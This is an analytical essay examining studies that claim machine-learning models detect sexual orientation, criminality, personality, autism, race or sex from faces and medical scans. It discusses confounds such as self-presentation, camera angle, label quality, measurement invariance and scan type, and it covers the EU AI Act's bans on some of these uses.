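Two Google researchers, Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell, and a Princeton psychologist, Todorov, gave the most detailed rival explanation in *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* They noticed that the composite faces differed in obvious ways unrelated to anatomy. For example, the average straight woman seemed to wear eyeshadow, and the average gay man seemed to wear glasses. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions online to find out whether such differences existed outside the dating site.

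Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women. Gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight men and women, and more of them said they liked how they looked in glasses. Among women under 40, those attracted to men wore contact lenses more often, although the two groups reported poor eyesight at about the same rate. This suggests that the difference in contact lens use reflects taste more than eyesight.

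The survey also tested two of Wang and Kosinski's hormonal explanations. They had suggested that gay men's fainter beards might come from low exposure to male hormones. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, goatee or moustache, but among men in their forties there was no difference. Fashion explains this pattern more easily than hormone exposure in the womb does. Wang and Kosinski had also linked straight men's darker skin to testosterone. But straight men in the survey were 29% more likely to work outdoors, and sunlight also darkens skin.

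Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then built a classifier that used no photographs. Given a pair of women, one lesbian and one straight, it labelled the one who wore eyeshadow as straight, and chose at random if both or neither did. It was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about make-up, lipstick, long hair, short hair, glasses and outdoor work, raised its accuracy to 70%, close to the network's 71%.

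They also found a physical difference that culture is unlikely to explain. Five of the 253 lesbians were over six feet tall, compared with 16 of the 3,333 straight women, so very tall women were about four times as common among the lesbians. But guessing that the taller woman of a pair was the lesbian was right only 51% of the time, because most women in both groups are of ordinary height. Height was the feature in this survey most likely to be biological, yet it was nearly useless for prediction, while wearing eyeshadow was a fairly good predictor. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a difference is innate.

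The people who answered the survey were not the people in the photographs, a limitation its summary does not mention. The survey therefore shows that habits differ and could produce such a score, but not that the network relied on them. Leuner tested some of these cues on actual pictures. In his collection, 57% of straight men and 44% of gay men had facial hair. When he balanced the groups so that half the men in each had facial hair, the AUC hardly changed, at 0.67. Balancing the groups for glasses gave the same result, so neither cue alone explains the men's score. But if a program has dozens of small cues, as in the calculation above, removing any one of them should make little difference. Testing grooming as a whole would require removing all the cues together.

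He also ran the models on pairs of portraits of Agüera y Arcas and his co-authors, who had changed their glasses, facial hair, make-up and camera angle between shots. All three models gave both portraits of each person the same label. This is weak evidence that the models don't rely on presentation, because there were only six pictures. They also had similar lighting, backgrounds and clothes, which would have helped the blurred model in particular.

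Camera angle can imitate differences in bone structure. A phone held below the face makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggested that straight men tend to photograph themselves from slightly below and straight women from above, while gay men and lesbians hold the camera level. This would produce the "masculine" and "feminine" proportions in the composites without any difference in the faces. Wang and Kosinski had chosen VGG-Face partly because it was trained to recognise the same person across different pictures, which should keep things like camera angle and expression from affecting its output. But Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, could still use that output to tell smiling faces from neutral ones with 92% accuracy, and to pick out the faces turned to the right without a mistake in 576 test images.

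Camera angle probably contributed something to the original score, but nobody has shown how much. Andrews and colleagues describe head tilt and camera angle as the most powerful signal in the study, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. In Leuner's photographs, the upward or downward angle of the head differed in the direction that the critics predicted, but its correlation with orientation was only .10 for women and .03 for men. He had already discarded pictures with large angles, which would weaken the correlation, and he measured the angles with commercial software that may not be accurate.

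Wang and Kosinski also argued that self-presentation didn't explain their results, since their classifier worked on Facebook photographs too. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that people also choose their own Facebook pictures. They cite an earlier experiment that did test self-presentation, by varying who chose the picture. Human judges identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves, and with 52% accuracy when the pictures came from friends' accounts.

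Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) argue more broadly, in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, that people always recognise someone's orientation in a social setting, and that studies which treat it as a purely biological signal remove the context that gives the result its meaning. A man on a dating site wants certain people to recognise that he is gay. If a program recognises it too, that is partly because he has made it recognisable.

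### A pattern without any people

People in real photographs may differ physically as well as in presentation, so there is always some doubt about which difference a classifier detects. In October 2026, Datta and colleagues removed that doubt by using computer-generated faces. They started from 1,002 artificial faces and asked image models by OpenAI and Google for "gay" and "straight" versions of each, in four racial variants. The instructions ruled out flags, symbols and extra people. Classifiers separated the two groups with 83 to 88% accuracy, even though every face was meant to appear in both.

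Even after five attempts, OpenAI's model refused 17 to 30% of the requests, depending on the source of the faces. It refused "gay" more often than "straight", so some faces were missing from one group. Google's model refused almost nothing, so its two groups contained nearly the same faces, and its results of 83 and 84% are better evidence.

A further analysis estimated how much the classifier relied on each part of the picture. Hair accounted for nearly half of the total for faces that looked female, about twice its share for faces that looked male. Datta and colleagues connect this with the old expectation that lesbians have short hair. The method also worked for criminal history, which nobody could read from an invented face. When the researchers asked for people with and without a criminal record, classifiers told the resulting faces apart with 71 to 87% accuracy.

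The experiment shows that a classifier can do as well as Wang and Kosinski's 2018 classifier, consistently across images from two companies' models, when the two groups contain no real people who could differ by nature. It does not show that the 2018 classifier had learned a stereotype, because the image models learned from pictures and text that people had made, and some of what they learned may be true of how gay and straight people dress or cut their hair.

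### The argument from robust patterns

A defender of the hormone explanation can accept all of this and still argue that the pattern in the real photographs must have a cause other than chance. The pattern appeared on two kinds of website, in several countries and with different models, and on this argument a fluke would have disappeared by now.

Andrews and colleagues accept that the pattern is robust. But they argue that even a pattern that isn't an artifact of data collection can have several possible causes, and that the face studies adopted one without ruling out the others.

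This answer is right, and the dating photographs illustrate it. The scores reflected real differences, since gay men on these sites posted brighter pictures and straight women wore more eyeshadow. But innate differences are only a small part of real ones, so the argument moves from a conclusion that replication supports, that the difference is real, to one that it does not, that the difference is innate.

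The argument could be stronger if the repeated studies had different weaknesses. A quirk of dating sites could not explain a pattern that also appeared in passport photographs and laboratory portraits. But self-presentation could explain all of these results, because the original study, the thesis and Dawei Wang's paper all used pictures that people had posted to attract partners, and people in the Facebook sample also chose how to appear.

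Kosinski's later work on politics suggests that accuracy falls when researchers control presentation. Simmons reports that a program working from more than a million social media photographs identified people's political orientation correctly 72% of the time. Kosinski told Simmons that such images contain many non-biological factors, including self-presentation, image quality and head position. In the 2024 study, in which participants wore black T-shirts and no make-up, the correlation was .22. If those participants were divided into a more liberal and a more conservative half, that would correspond to picking the right person from a pair about 60% of the time. The advantage over guessing thus fell from 22 percentage points to about 10. Part of the fall is probably due to the T-shirts, and part may be due to the much smaller sample, since a model trained on 591 people learns less than one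 trained on a million.

A similar study of sexual orientation, with standard photographs and a device to hold the head still, could show whether any of the signal remains when grooming and camera angle are controlled. A remaining signal could still come from weight, sun exposure or habitual expression. To test the hormone theory, researchers would need to measure hormone levels before birth, follow the children into adulthood, and see whether those levels predicted both their faces and their orientation.

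## Does the model measure the trait it is said to measure?

The dating-site users in Wang and Kosinski's study had at least stated their own sexual orientation. Labels for criminality, personality or autism are harder to obtain, so researchers often use something easier to collect, such as a police photograph or the topic of a website. The model then learns to predict this substitute, which may not correspond to the trait.

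### Testing a score against its name

Psychologists test construct validity partly by checking whether a score agrees with other measures of the same trait. They call this agreement convergent validity. For example, scores on a new anxiety questionnaire should correlate with the ratings of clinicians who interviewed the same people without seeing their answers. In an early test of this kind, Alice Lee compared skull size with ability and found no meaningful correlation.

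A score should also correlate only weakly with traits that are supposed to be different, a property called discriminant validity. If the anxiety questionnaire correlates more strongly with reading speed than with the clinicians' ratings, it measures reading more than anxiety.

Comparisons between groups need measurement invariance as well: people with the same level of the trait must get the same expected score whatever their group. A simple model of a score is

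score = τ_g + λ_g × trait + error

Here g is the person's group. τ_g (tau) is a fixed amount that the measure adds for everyone in that group, and λ_g (lambda) is how many points the score rises for each extra point of the trait. The error differs from person to person but averages zero in each group. The measure is invariant if τ and λ are the same for both groups.

Suppose that software rates job applicants' confidence from recorded interviews. Groups A and B are equally confident, with a true average of 50, and λ is 1 for both. But the software copes badly with B's accent and takes five points off everyone in B, so τ is 0 for A and –5 for B. The average scores are then:

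- Group A: 0 + 1 × 50 = 50
- Group B: –5 + 1 × 50 = 45

The software reports a five-point gap between groups that do not differ. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, and an employer accepts everyone who scores above 50, half of group A will pass but only 31% of group B.

An ordinary validation study could easily miss this, because taking five points off everyone in B does not change the correlation between score and confidence within B. The software would look equally valid in both groups. Comparing the two averages would not reveal the fault either, since a five-point gap could come from τ, a true difference, or both. B could even be more confident on average, with a larger penalty hiding the difference.

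Equal averages do not guarantee a fair measure. If B had a λ of 0.8 and a τ of 10, both groups would average 50, but an applicant with a true confidence of 70 would score 70 in A and 66 in B.

To find such faults, researchers need more than one measure of the trait. With a questionnaire, they can check whether people from different groups with the same overall level of the trait answer each question alike. This can reveal a single biased question, but not a bias that affects every question equally. A face model that produces a single score has no separate questions to compare, so its developers need an outside measure that is fair to both groups.

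Training on biased labels makes the problem worse. If the interview software was trained on ratings from managers who marked B down five points for accent, the model that best matched those ratings would do the same. This would raise its score on a held-out test, because the test uses the managers' ratings too.

### Conviction as a label for criminality

In *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, Wu and Zhang (2016) defend a program that sorted Chinese men into criminals and non-criminals by their faces. The original study, which they append, used 1,856 identity photographs of men aged 18 to 55 with no beards or scars. The best of its four models, a neural network, was right 89.5% of the time and had an AUC of 0.95. Calling every man a non-criminal would have been right 61% of the time. Wu and Zhang described the method as "free of any biases of subjective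 judgments of human observers".

The network learned from labels that depended on human decisions, although it judged the photographs without human help. Of the 730 "criminals", 330 were wanted suspects who may not have been convicted. A city police department supplied the other photographs. The 1,126 "non-criminals" were men whose pictures came from the web, and some of them may have broken the law. The count of "criminals" is also unreliable, since the paper's figures for violent and non-violent criminals add up to 771, not 730.

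A conviction also depends on whom the police investigate, who can afford a good lawyer and whom a judge believes. If judges distrust a certain kind of face, men with that face will be overrepresented among the convicted, and a model can learn to treat the face as a sign of crime. Wu and Zhang acknowledge in their reply that automated inference is objective only if the labels are free of human bias. They call their decision to take convictions at face value "a serious oversight". They also had no data on the men's social and economic status, and expect that controlling for it would have lowered the accuracy.

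The reply also gives the study a different purpose, to test whether a machine could learn people's first impressions of a stranger. For that, the labels should have been people's ratings of their first impressions from the photographs. The original study had cited Todorov, whose models predict such ratings and who later criticized Wang and Kosinski. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, point out that an impression may be wrong about the person even if most observers share it.

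As in Leuner's replication, the model could also have learned to recognise where the photographs came from. Bowyer and colleagues note that the criminal pictures came through the police and the others from the web. Wu and Zhang had tried to reduce this risk by cropping out the background and clothes, converting the pictures to grey, evening out the brightness and adding random noise to hide traces of the cameras. The network was still right 77% of the time on the noisiest pictures. Simpler models that used only the positions of points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth did about as well. Traces of the cameras are therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

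These precautions do not rule out a difference in expression. The model relied on three features in particular. On the paper's normalised scale, the criminals' upper lips curved about 20% more, the inner corners of their eyes were about 6% closer together, and the angle from the tip of the nose to the corners of the mouth was about 23% narrower. A slight smile flattens the upper lip and widens the mouth, so faint smiles among the non-criminals could produce the first and third differences. Organisations such as estate agencies and law firms had most of the non-criminals' pictures taken for their websites, so the men had a reason to look friendly. Wu and Zhang reply that their Chinese students and colleagues saw no smiles. But those viewers found the non-criminal faces "somewhat more relaxed", and Wu and Zhang admit they had not controlled for such faint expressions.

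Wu and Zhang also retrained the models with shuffled labels. Accuracy fell to 48%, and they concluded that only an "intrinsic separability" of the two sets could explain the original score. The test makes a fluke unlikely, but accuracy would also have fallen if the models had been detecting relaxed mouths, because shuffling the labels breaks every link between the pictures and the groups, including the misleading ones.

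Bowyer and colleagues showed that a model can score well without any information about crime. They trained a simple classifier to separate 1,721 American police mugshots from 1,721 pictures in a public collection of faces, and it classified 96% of the held-out pictures correctly. They then gave it 689 photographs from a third collection, whose subjects had probably never committed a crime, and it classed 63% of them as criminals. Mugshots differ from ordinary pictures more obviously than Wu and Zhang's identity photographs differed from each other, so this does not prove that Wu and Zhang's model made the same mistake, but it does show why they needed to test it on photographs from a new source. Wu and Zhang tried their model on only ten students, as a test of reliability, and it gave the same answer for different pictures of the same student more than 83% of the time.

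A better design would take both groups from the same source. Bowyer and colleagues suggest comparing identical twins when only one has a criminal record, or two similar-looking people cropped from the same team photograph. They also propose that journals reject any study in which each label comes from a different source.

They go further and argue that no general criminality detector is possible. They imagine five pictures of one man, taken before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. Labelling all five "criminal" assumes that he was born one, as Lombroso believed of some offenders. Labelling only the later ones assumes that planning, crime or conviction changes the face. Laws also differ between states, so a marijuana user can become a criminal by crossing the border, even though his appearance hasn't changed.

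This is a strong argument against the idea that criminality is a fixed trait visible in the face. A program could still predict convictions better than chance just by recognising young men, who commit more crime than old women, but it would then be measuring age and sex rather than criminality.

### From questionnaire answers to personality scores

Personality researchers have better labels, because they can ask people about themselves. They commonly use the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The study of 96,000 business graduates by Guenzel and colleagues relies on such labels indirectly, through several steps.

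Kachur, Osin and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images*, collected questionnaires and photographs from 12,447 volunteers. They trained separate neural networks for men and women to predict the answers from the pictures. They later expanded the sample to 128,453 people and updated the algorithm. Guenzel and colleagues then ran the updated version on the graduates' LinkedIn photographs and called the results the "Photo Big 5". The graduates did not fill in a personality questionnaire for the study, so their scores are predictions of the answers they might have given.

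In the volunteers' data, the correlation between predicted scores and actual answers ranged from 0.14 for women's openness to 0.36 for men's conscientiousness, so the two shared between 2% and 13% of their variation. Kachur and colleagues calculate that the network would correctly rank two random people on a typical trait 58% of the time.

Guenzel and colleagues compare these correlations with those between people's self-descriptions and their co-workers' ratings, which range from 0.30 to 0.41. The comparison makes the photo scores look better than they should, because the network was trained to reproduce self-descriptions, while co-workers form their opinions independently. Agreement between the photo scores and co-workers' ratings of the same graduates would have been much better evidence that the scores measure personality.

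The evidence is mixed on discriminant validity, which is whether the scores measure something distinct from other traits. Guenzel and colleagues had grades and admission-test scores for some of the graduates, and most of these correlated only weakly with the photo scores, so the photo scores are not simply a measure of academic ability. Among women, however, the extraversion score correlated at –0.30 with results on the mathematical part of the admission test. In Kachur and colleagues' validation, the same kind of score correlated at only 0.27 with women's answers about extraversion. On these figures, women's "extraversion" scores are about as strongly related to their math results as to their own descriptions of how outgoing they are, although the two samples were different and the one with test results was fairly small.

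The relationships among the five scores are more worrying. If the scores measure the traits, they should be related to one another roughly as the traits are. For men, they are not:

| Pair of traits (men) | Volunteers' answers | Volunteers' predicted scores | Business graduates' photo scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | 0.41 | 0.55 | –0.30 |
| Conscientiousness and openness | –0.12 | –0.40 | 0.64 |
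| Agreeableness and openness | 0.20 | –0.32 | –0.51 |

Among the volunteers, men who called themselves agreeable also tended to call themselves conscientious, but among the graduates, men who scored high on one trait tended to score low on the other. The reversal may reflect the unusual people business schools select, although the women in the same study don't show it, and their scores for the two traits correlate at 0.51. The updated algorithm may also produce different scores from the published one. Whatever the reason, the published validation is weak support for the men's scores.

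Guenzel and colleagues have good evidence that the scores are stable. They had two photographs of each of 273 graduates, taken eight years apart on average, and people who scored high on one usually scored high on the other. This makes it unlikely that a single odd picture determines someone's result. But the scores could be stable without measuring personality, because the shape of a person's jaw and their taste in photographs can also stay the same for eight years.

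They also found that the scores predicted pay. In their March 2025 draft, they ranked the graduates by how "desirable" the personalities inferred from their photos were, weighting each trait by its estimated link with pay. They then compared what the top and bottom fifths earned in their first jobs after business school.

| Pay gap between top and bottom fifths | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Before most controls | 8.4% | 11.8% |
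| After controls for race, age, attractiveness, picture quality and school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
| After a further control for occupation | 2.8% | 4.2% |

The pay figures are also a model's output. Revelio Labs, which supplied the data, estimated the graduates' pay from their job title, employer, location, experience and seniority, without seeing their contracts. Two graduates who match on all of these get much the same estimate, even if one negotiated a far higher salary. The gaps therefore describe the kinds of job that people with different photo scores hold, not what individuals earned. The February 2026 working paper by Guenzel and colleagues puts more emphasis on this sorting into jobs and reports higher wages for people whose traits match what their occupation demands.

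A correlation with pay does not show that a score measures the trait it is named after. Height may predict pay too, but it is not a measure of conscientiousness. Guenzel and colleagues offer better evidence by comparing their results with questionnaire studies, which also find that conscientious and extraverted people do well at work. The similarity gives the labels some support, though a rough match is fairly easy to get with only five traits.

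To explain why faces might reveal personality, they cite research attributing 30 to 60% of the variation in the Big Five traits to genetic differences, and other research linking particular genes to nose and jaw shape. They treat genes as only one of several possible links and leave the mechanism to other researchers. But they also write that the scores come from features that are "immutable—or at least difficult to alter", which partly assumes what the mechanism is. Kachur and colleagues are more careful, saying that they cannot attribute all of the network's success to the shape of the face, and that choosing a photograph is itself a behaviour.

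Anyone who used these scores to compare the personalities of races would also need to show that τ and λ were the same for each race. Kachur and colleagues report correlations separately for men and women but not for each race, and even matching correlations across races would not rule out a constant shift. Guenzel and colleagues control for race when they estimate the link with pay, which removes a constant shift from that estimate but does not show how large the shift is.

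### Autism labels from websites

A popular set of photographs for training autism detectors had even worse labels. According to The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications*, a retired engineer, Gerald Piosenka, assembled it in 2019 and posted it on Kaggle, a site for sharing data. It contained more than 2,900 pictures of children's faces, half of them labeled "autistic". Piosenka had downloaded pictures from websites about autism, and nobody had confirmed the children's diagnoses. A child pictured on such a site might be an autistic child's sibling or a model.

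The psychologist Dorothy Bishop told The Transmitter that the method was "absolute bonkers". She said the lighting, angles and expressions varied so much that they would hide any real difference between the groups. That is true only of variation unrelated to the labels. If autism websites favour a certain kind of picture, a model can learn to recognise that kind of picture instead.

With labels this poor, high accuracy can even be evidence against a model. Suppose that half the pictures show children labelled "autistic", that a fifth of those children are not autistic, and that all the other labels are right. A perfect test for autism would fail to match the labels for a tenth of the pictures, so it would score 90%. A model that scored 95% would have to be using something other than autism to match the labels.

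Publishers began to act on a large scale in late 2025. Springer Nature decided to retract 38 publications that had used the pictures and, for all but one, to remove everything except the title, authors and retraction notice. In one notice, Scientific Reports explained that the pictures came with no clinical history or confirmed diagnosis, and no documented consent from the children or their parents. That December, PLOS One retracted and removed two 2025 papers that For Better Science's *Burt this bloke wont kaggle* (2026) lists among those trained on versions of the same pictures. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Springer Nature retracts 38 papers over autism dataset* later reported that Springer Nature had completed most of its retractions and that the engineering body IEEE had attached expressions of concern to 25 articles. Several papers from other publishers remained available without a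 retraction.

The retractions leave open whether autistic and non-autistic children's faces differ on average. The face and brain develop at about the same time before birth, so some researchers have looked for small facial differences. Gail Alvares, an autism researcher in Australia, told The Transmitter that the question is legitimate, but that answering it requires a large set of standardised photographs, taken with consent, of children whose diagnoses clinicians have confirmed or ruled out. Even if such a study found an average difference, a face would be a poor substitute for a diagnosis, which depends on behaviour.

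Some studies do not explain how anyone decided which face belonged in which category, so readers cannot tell what the reported accuracy measures. Andrews and colleagues describe one such study, by Kabir and others, in which a program sorted faces from the web into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal" with 89.5% accuracy.

### What European law prohibits

Since February 2, 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned some of these uses whether or not the model is accurate. One ban covers systems that use biometric data, such as measurements of a face, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A company that sold a program for inferring customers' sexual orientation from their photographs would break this rule even if the program did no better than chance. The ban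 has exceptions for labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric data and for some police work.

Criminality is not on that list, but another ban covers predicting whether someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on their personality traits and characteristics. A police force that used only Wu and Zhang's classifier to pick out suspects would almost certainly break it. Wu and Zhang themselves oppose any practical use of their method. They calculate that, at a crime rate of 0.36%, a man flagged by the classifier would have only about a 4% chance of being a criminal. But the word "solely" limits the ban, and the Act still allows software to support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to the crime.

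Personality and health are also missing from the biometric list, so an employer could use something like the Photo Big 5 to screen applicants without breaking that ban, provided the system did not also infer a listed characteristic. The Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, which brings duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. These duties start later than the bans. A separate ban on inferring emotions at work is unlikely to apply to a lasting trait such as conscientiousness. The Act does not ban autism detectors as such, though they may have to meet the rules for medical devices.

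The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* puts the maximum fine for a prohibited practice at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but describes enforcement as highly fragmented. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the bans, but the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation. The Act exempts systems that researchers develop and use solely for scientific research. A European university could therefore repeat most of these studies, subject to data protection law, and publish a claim that two groups differ by nature.

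## What besides innate difference could produce the result?

Even a model that accurately measures the trait it is meant to measure can find a gap between two groups that has nothing to do with inheritance. The gap may come from how people entered the sample, which machine took their pictures, or how they have lived. Researchers can test these explanations one at a time with medical scans, because hospitals record much more about each picture than a dating site does.

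### Confounding, selection and shortcuts

Epidemiologists often draw rival explanations as causal diagrams, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. "Illness → X-ray → score" means that illness changes the X-ray and the X-ray changes the model's score. But two things can be correlated when neither causes the other.

Confounding is the most familiar way for this to happen. Suppose a study combines X-rays from two hospitals, one of which treats mostly people from group A and has newer machines. The diagram is

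group ← hospital → machine → score

Hospitals use different machines and have different proportions of group A patients, so group and score will be correlated even if the patients' bodies are alike. Comparing patients within each hospital removes this false association.

Selection into the sample has a different diagram:

group → enters the sample ← illness

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, of whom 100 are seriously ill and 900 have mild symptoms. All the seriously ill people go to hospital. So do 300 of those with mild symptoms in group A, but only 100 in group B, because fewer people in group B have insurance. In the hospital's records, 25% of group A's patients are seriously ill (100 of 400), compared with 50% of group B's (100 of 200). A researcher who saw only those records would wrongly conclude that group B is sicker. Real collections are selective too. MIMIC-CXR, a public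 collection of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital, leans towards intensive-care and emergency patients, according to *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (2026).

A shortcut is an incidental cue that a model uses in place of the intended trait. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes COVID-19 models that had learned to recognise which institution an image came from instead of the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) gives chest drains as another example. Doctors insert these tubes to treat conditions such as a collapsed lung, so a model can score well by spotting the tube and then miss the patients who still need one. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) connects shortcuts with causal diagrams by describing shortcuts as correlations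 that confounders induce. A model takes a shortcut when it uses a confounder in the data to make its predictions.

### A gap that disappears within each type of scan

Suppose a model flags 50% of portable chest X-rays as abnormal and 10% of those from fixed machines, whatever the patient's group. In group A, 20% of patients have portable scans, and in group B 60% do. For 1,000 patients in each group, the results are:

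| Group | Portable scans | Flagged | Fixed scans | Flagged | All flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 100 | 800 | 80 | 180 (18%) |
| B | 600 | 300 | 400 | 40 | 340 (34%) |

The model flags group B almost twice as often as group A, but it flags both groups at the same rate among patients with the same type of scan. If 40% of each group had portable scans, the model would flag 26% of each.

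Scan type matters in real hospitals as well. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) explains that the best chest X-ray is a posteroanterior (PA) view, for which the patient stands and the beam passes from back to front. Patients too ill to stand usually get an anteroposterior (AP) view, often from a portable machine at the bedside. The beam then passes from front to back, which makes the heart look bigger than it is. In 112,104 X-rays from a US government collection, *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* found higher odds of several abnormalities in AP views than in PA views, and more than three times the odds of consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung. The difference remained after adjustment for age and sex. It probably reflects both the imaging and the patients'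 illness.

The 16-point gap in the invented example can therefore be interpreted in two ways. If group B's hospital simply owns more portable machines, and the model gives too much weight to whether a scan is portable, the gap is an artefact. But group B may have more portable scans because its members arrive sicker, perhaps after putting off care they could not afford. The gap would then reflect a real difference in health, though not an innate one. The table is the same in both cases, so choosing between them requires knowing why the staff used the portable machine.

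### Predicting race from medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The AUC for identifying Black patients was 0.94 to 0.99 on three large collections of chest X-rays, and 0.96 to 0.98 when a network trained on one collection was tested on another. Radiologists generally consider the task impossible. Networks also distinguished Black from White patients using CT scans, mammograms and X-rays of the neck.

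The researchers defined race as a social, political and legal construct and used patients' own descriptions of their race, not genetic ancestry. They then tested whether known differences between the groups could explain the scores.

| Possible explanation | What the model used | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Breast density | density alone | 0.54 |
| Disease | diagnoses alone | up to 0.61 |
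| Several factors together | age, sex, diagnoses and body size | up to 0.65 |
| Disease | X-rays with no abnormal finding | 0.94 |
| Bone density | X-rays with the brightest areas clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |

None of the recorded factors came close to matching the networks' scores. Networks trained on images from a single hospital or type of equipment still worked. Removing any one part of the picture made little difference, and in most cases a ninth of the picture worked nearly as well as the whole. Some networks performed well on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays.

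These tests cannot rule out proxies for race, although Gichoya and colleagues state in their abstract that the detection is not due to them. Body-mass index does not record where a person carries fat or muscle, and a diagnosis does not record how advanced a disease is. An X-ray contains some of this detail. The AUC was also only 0.75 when they trained a network on data with the same distribution of diseases in each group, which fits their conclusion less well. Having fewer images to train on may explain part of the drop, but the paper's main text does not discuss it.

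Many weak cues could also add up, as they can in dating photographs. By the same formula, about 177 independent cues, each differing between two groups by only 0.2 standard deviations, would give an AUC of 0.97. Removing 60 of them would lower the AUC only to about 0.94, so masking one region at a time could easily fail to reveal their effect. Gichoya and colleagues accept that a combination of features could be partly responsible.

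Later studies looked more closely at how hospitals take and process the images. Lotter's 2024 study found that acquisition settings influence the recognition of race, and that correcting for them reduced a bias towards missing disease in some groups. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes such settings, including view position, as major contributors. But view position can hardly be the whole explanation. In a collection described in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), 76% of White patients' images and 69% of Black patients' were AP views. Predicting race from the view alone would give an AUC of 0.535, where 0.5 is chance.

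Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, reduced 298,827 X-rays to counts of how many pixels had each shade of grey, which removed the anatomy. From these counts, their best model separated Black patients from all others with a reported AUC of 0.77. That figure may be a mistake, because their neural network had an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 0.68 on the same task, and the best model's accuracy and AUC look like the same two numbers swapped. Either AUC is well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

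The grey levels could reflect the machine's settings, the patient's build or both. Burns and colleagues therefore restricted the data to one scanner model, a fixed tube voltage and a narrow range of exposure. Networks given the full images still reached an AUC of 0.99. This is strong evidence that those settings were not the main cause, though the restrictions did not remove differences in build.

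Some of the cues are probably anatomical. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* reports what changed in an X-ray as a classifier became more confident that the patient was Black. The bones stood out more, the collarbones sat lower and the upper lungs looked smaller. The expert panel linked the more prominent bones to higher mineral density, but warned that confounding, unequal diagnosis of lung disease and social conditions could also contribute to such findings. Classifiers may not need the bones, however, since clipping the brightest areas hardly affected Gichoya and colleagues' networks.

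Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023), in *Not So Black and White*, tested whether models that predict race do so partly by detecting age and sex. They built test sets with equal numbers of White and non-White patients and varied the share of White patients who were women, and of non-White patients who were men, from 0 to 100%. The AUC fell from about 0.93 to 0.87, and a similar test with age lowered it to 0.85. They concluded that the models may predict race mainly from other features. The drop suggests that the model used sex and age a little. If it had relied mainly on them, reversing their relation to race should have pushed the AUC below 0.5.

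Whether models that diagnose disease use race is a separate question. Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to recognise diseases, froze it, and tested how well its internal features predicted race. The AUC was 0.64, far below that of networks trained to predict race. Cropping the images to the lungs lowered the AUC from 0.62 to 0.59 on a second hospital's X-rays, with almost no loss of diagnostic performance, but made no difference on the first hospital's. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* reports a similar contrast for mammograms. Race models had an AUC of 0.95 when trained directly and about 0.8 when built on networks that had learned to estimate breast density.

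A network can contain information about race without using it for a diagnosis, but training it on biased data can cause it to do so. *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases* (2025) reports an experiment that deliberately unbalanced the race or sex of patients in collections of brain scans. Classifiers for Alzheimer's disease then used both race and sex as shortcuts, although people cannot easily see either in a scan.

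Most of the original AUC of about 0.97 remains unexplained. Researchers could attribute the remainder to innate difference by elimination only if they had ruled out every other cause, and nobody has measured all the ways in which diet, work, pollution, past illness and medical care can alter a body over fifty years. Inherited differences in bone or body proportions may well contribute, since ancestry affects appearance and is correlated with self-described race. To estimate their share, researchers would have to record ancestry and living conditions separately, and find enough people whose living conditions differ from those typical of their ancestry.

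### Predicting sex from brain scans

A biological contribution is much easier to defend for sex. In February 2024 a team led by Srikanth Ryali, Yuan Zhang and Vinod Menon published a model that was more than 90% accurate at telling whether a scan of brain activity came from a woman or a man. Stanford Medicine (2024) announced that the findings helped resolve a long controversy over whether reliable sex differences exist in the brain. The paper's abstract, quoted in Assistant Village Idiot's *Male and Female Brains* (2024), reports results from about 1,500 young adults in three independent groups. In some brain networks, the sexes differed by more than 1.5 standard deviations.

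GEN's *AI finds women and men differ with respect to brain organization* quotes the team calling sex a "biological determinant" of how the brain is organised. That term fits the evidence less well than the team's own caveat, reported by Medical Xpress (2024), that the work does not address whether the differences arise early in life, or come from hormones or from the different circumstances men and women encounter.

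Lockhart, Fuentes and colleagues (2025), in *Not so binary or generalizable*, replied that the model misclassified 18% of people outside its training sample. They also criticised a plot in which men and women separated perfectly. The plot used features the network had developed to tell them apart, and such a separation is easy to produce with millions of adjustable parameters and only 1,500 people. This is a good objection to the idea of two distinct kinds of brain, but a weaker one to the existence of a pattern, because 82% accuracy is still far better than guessing.

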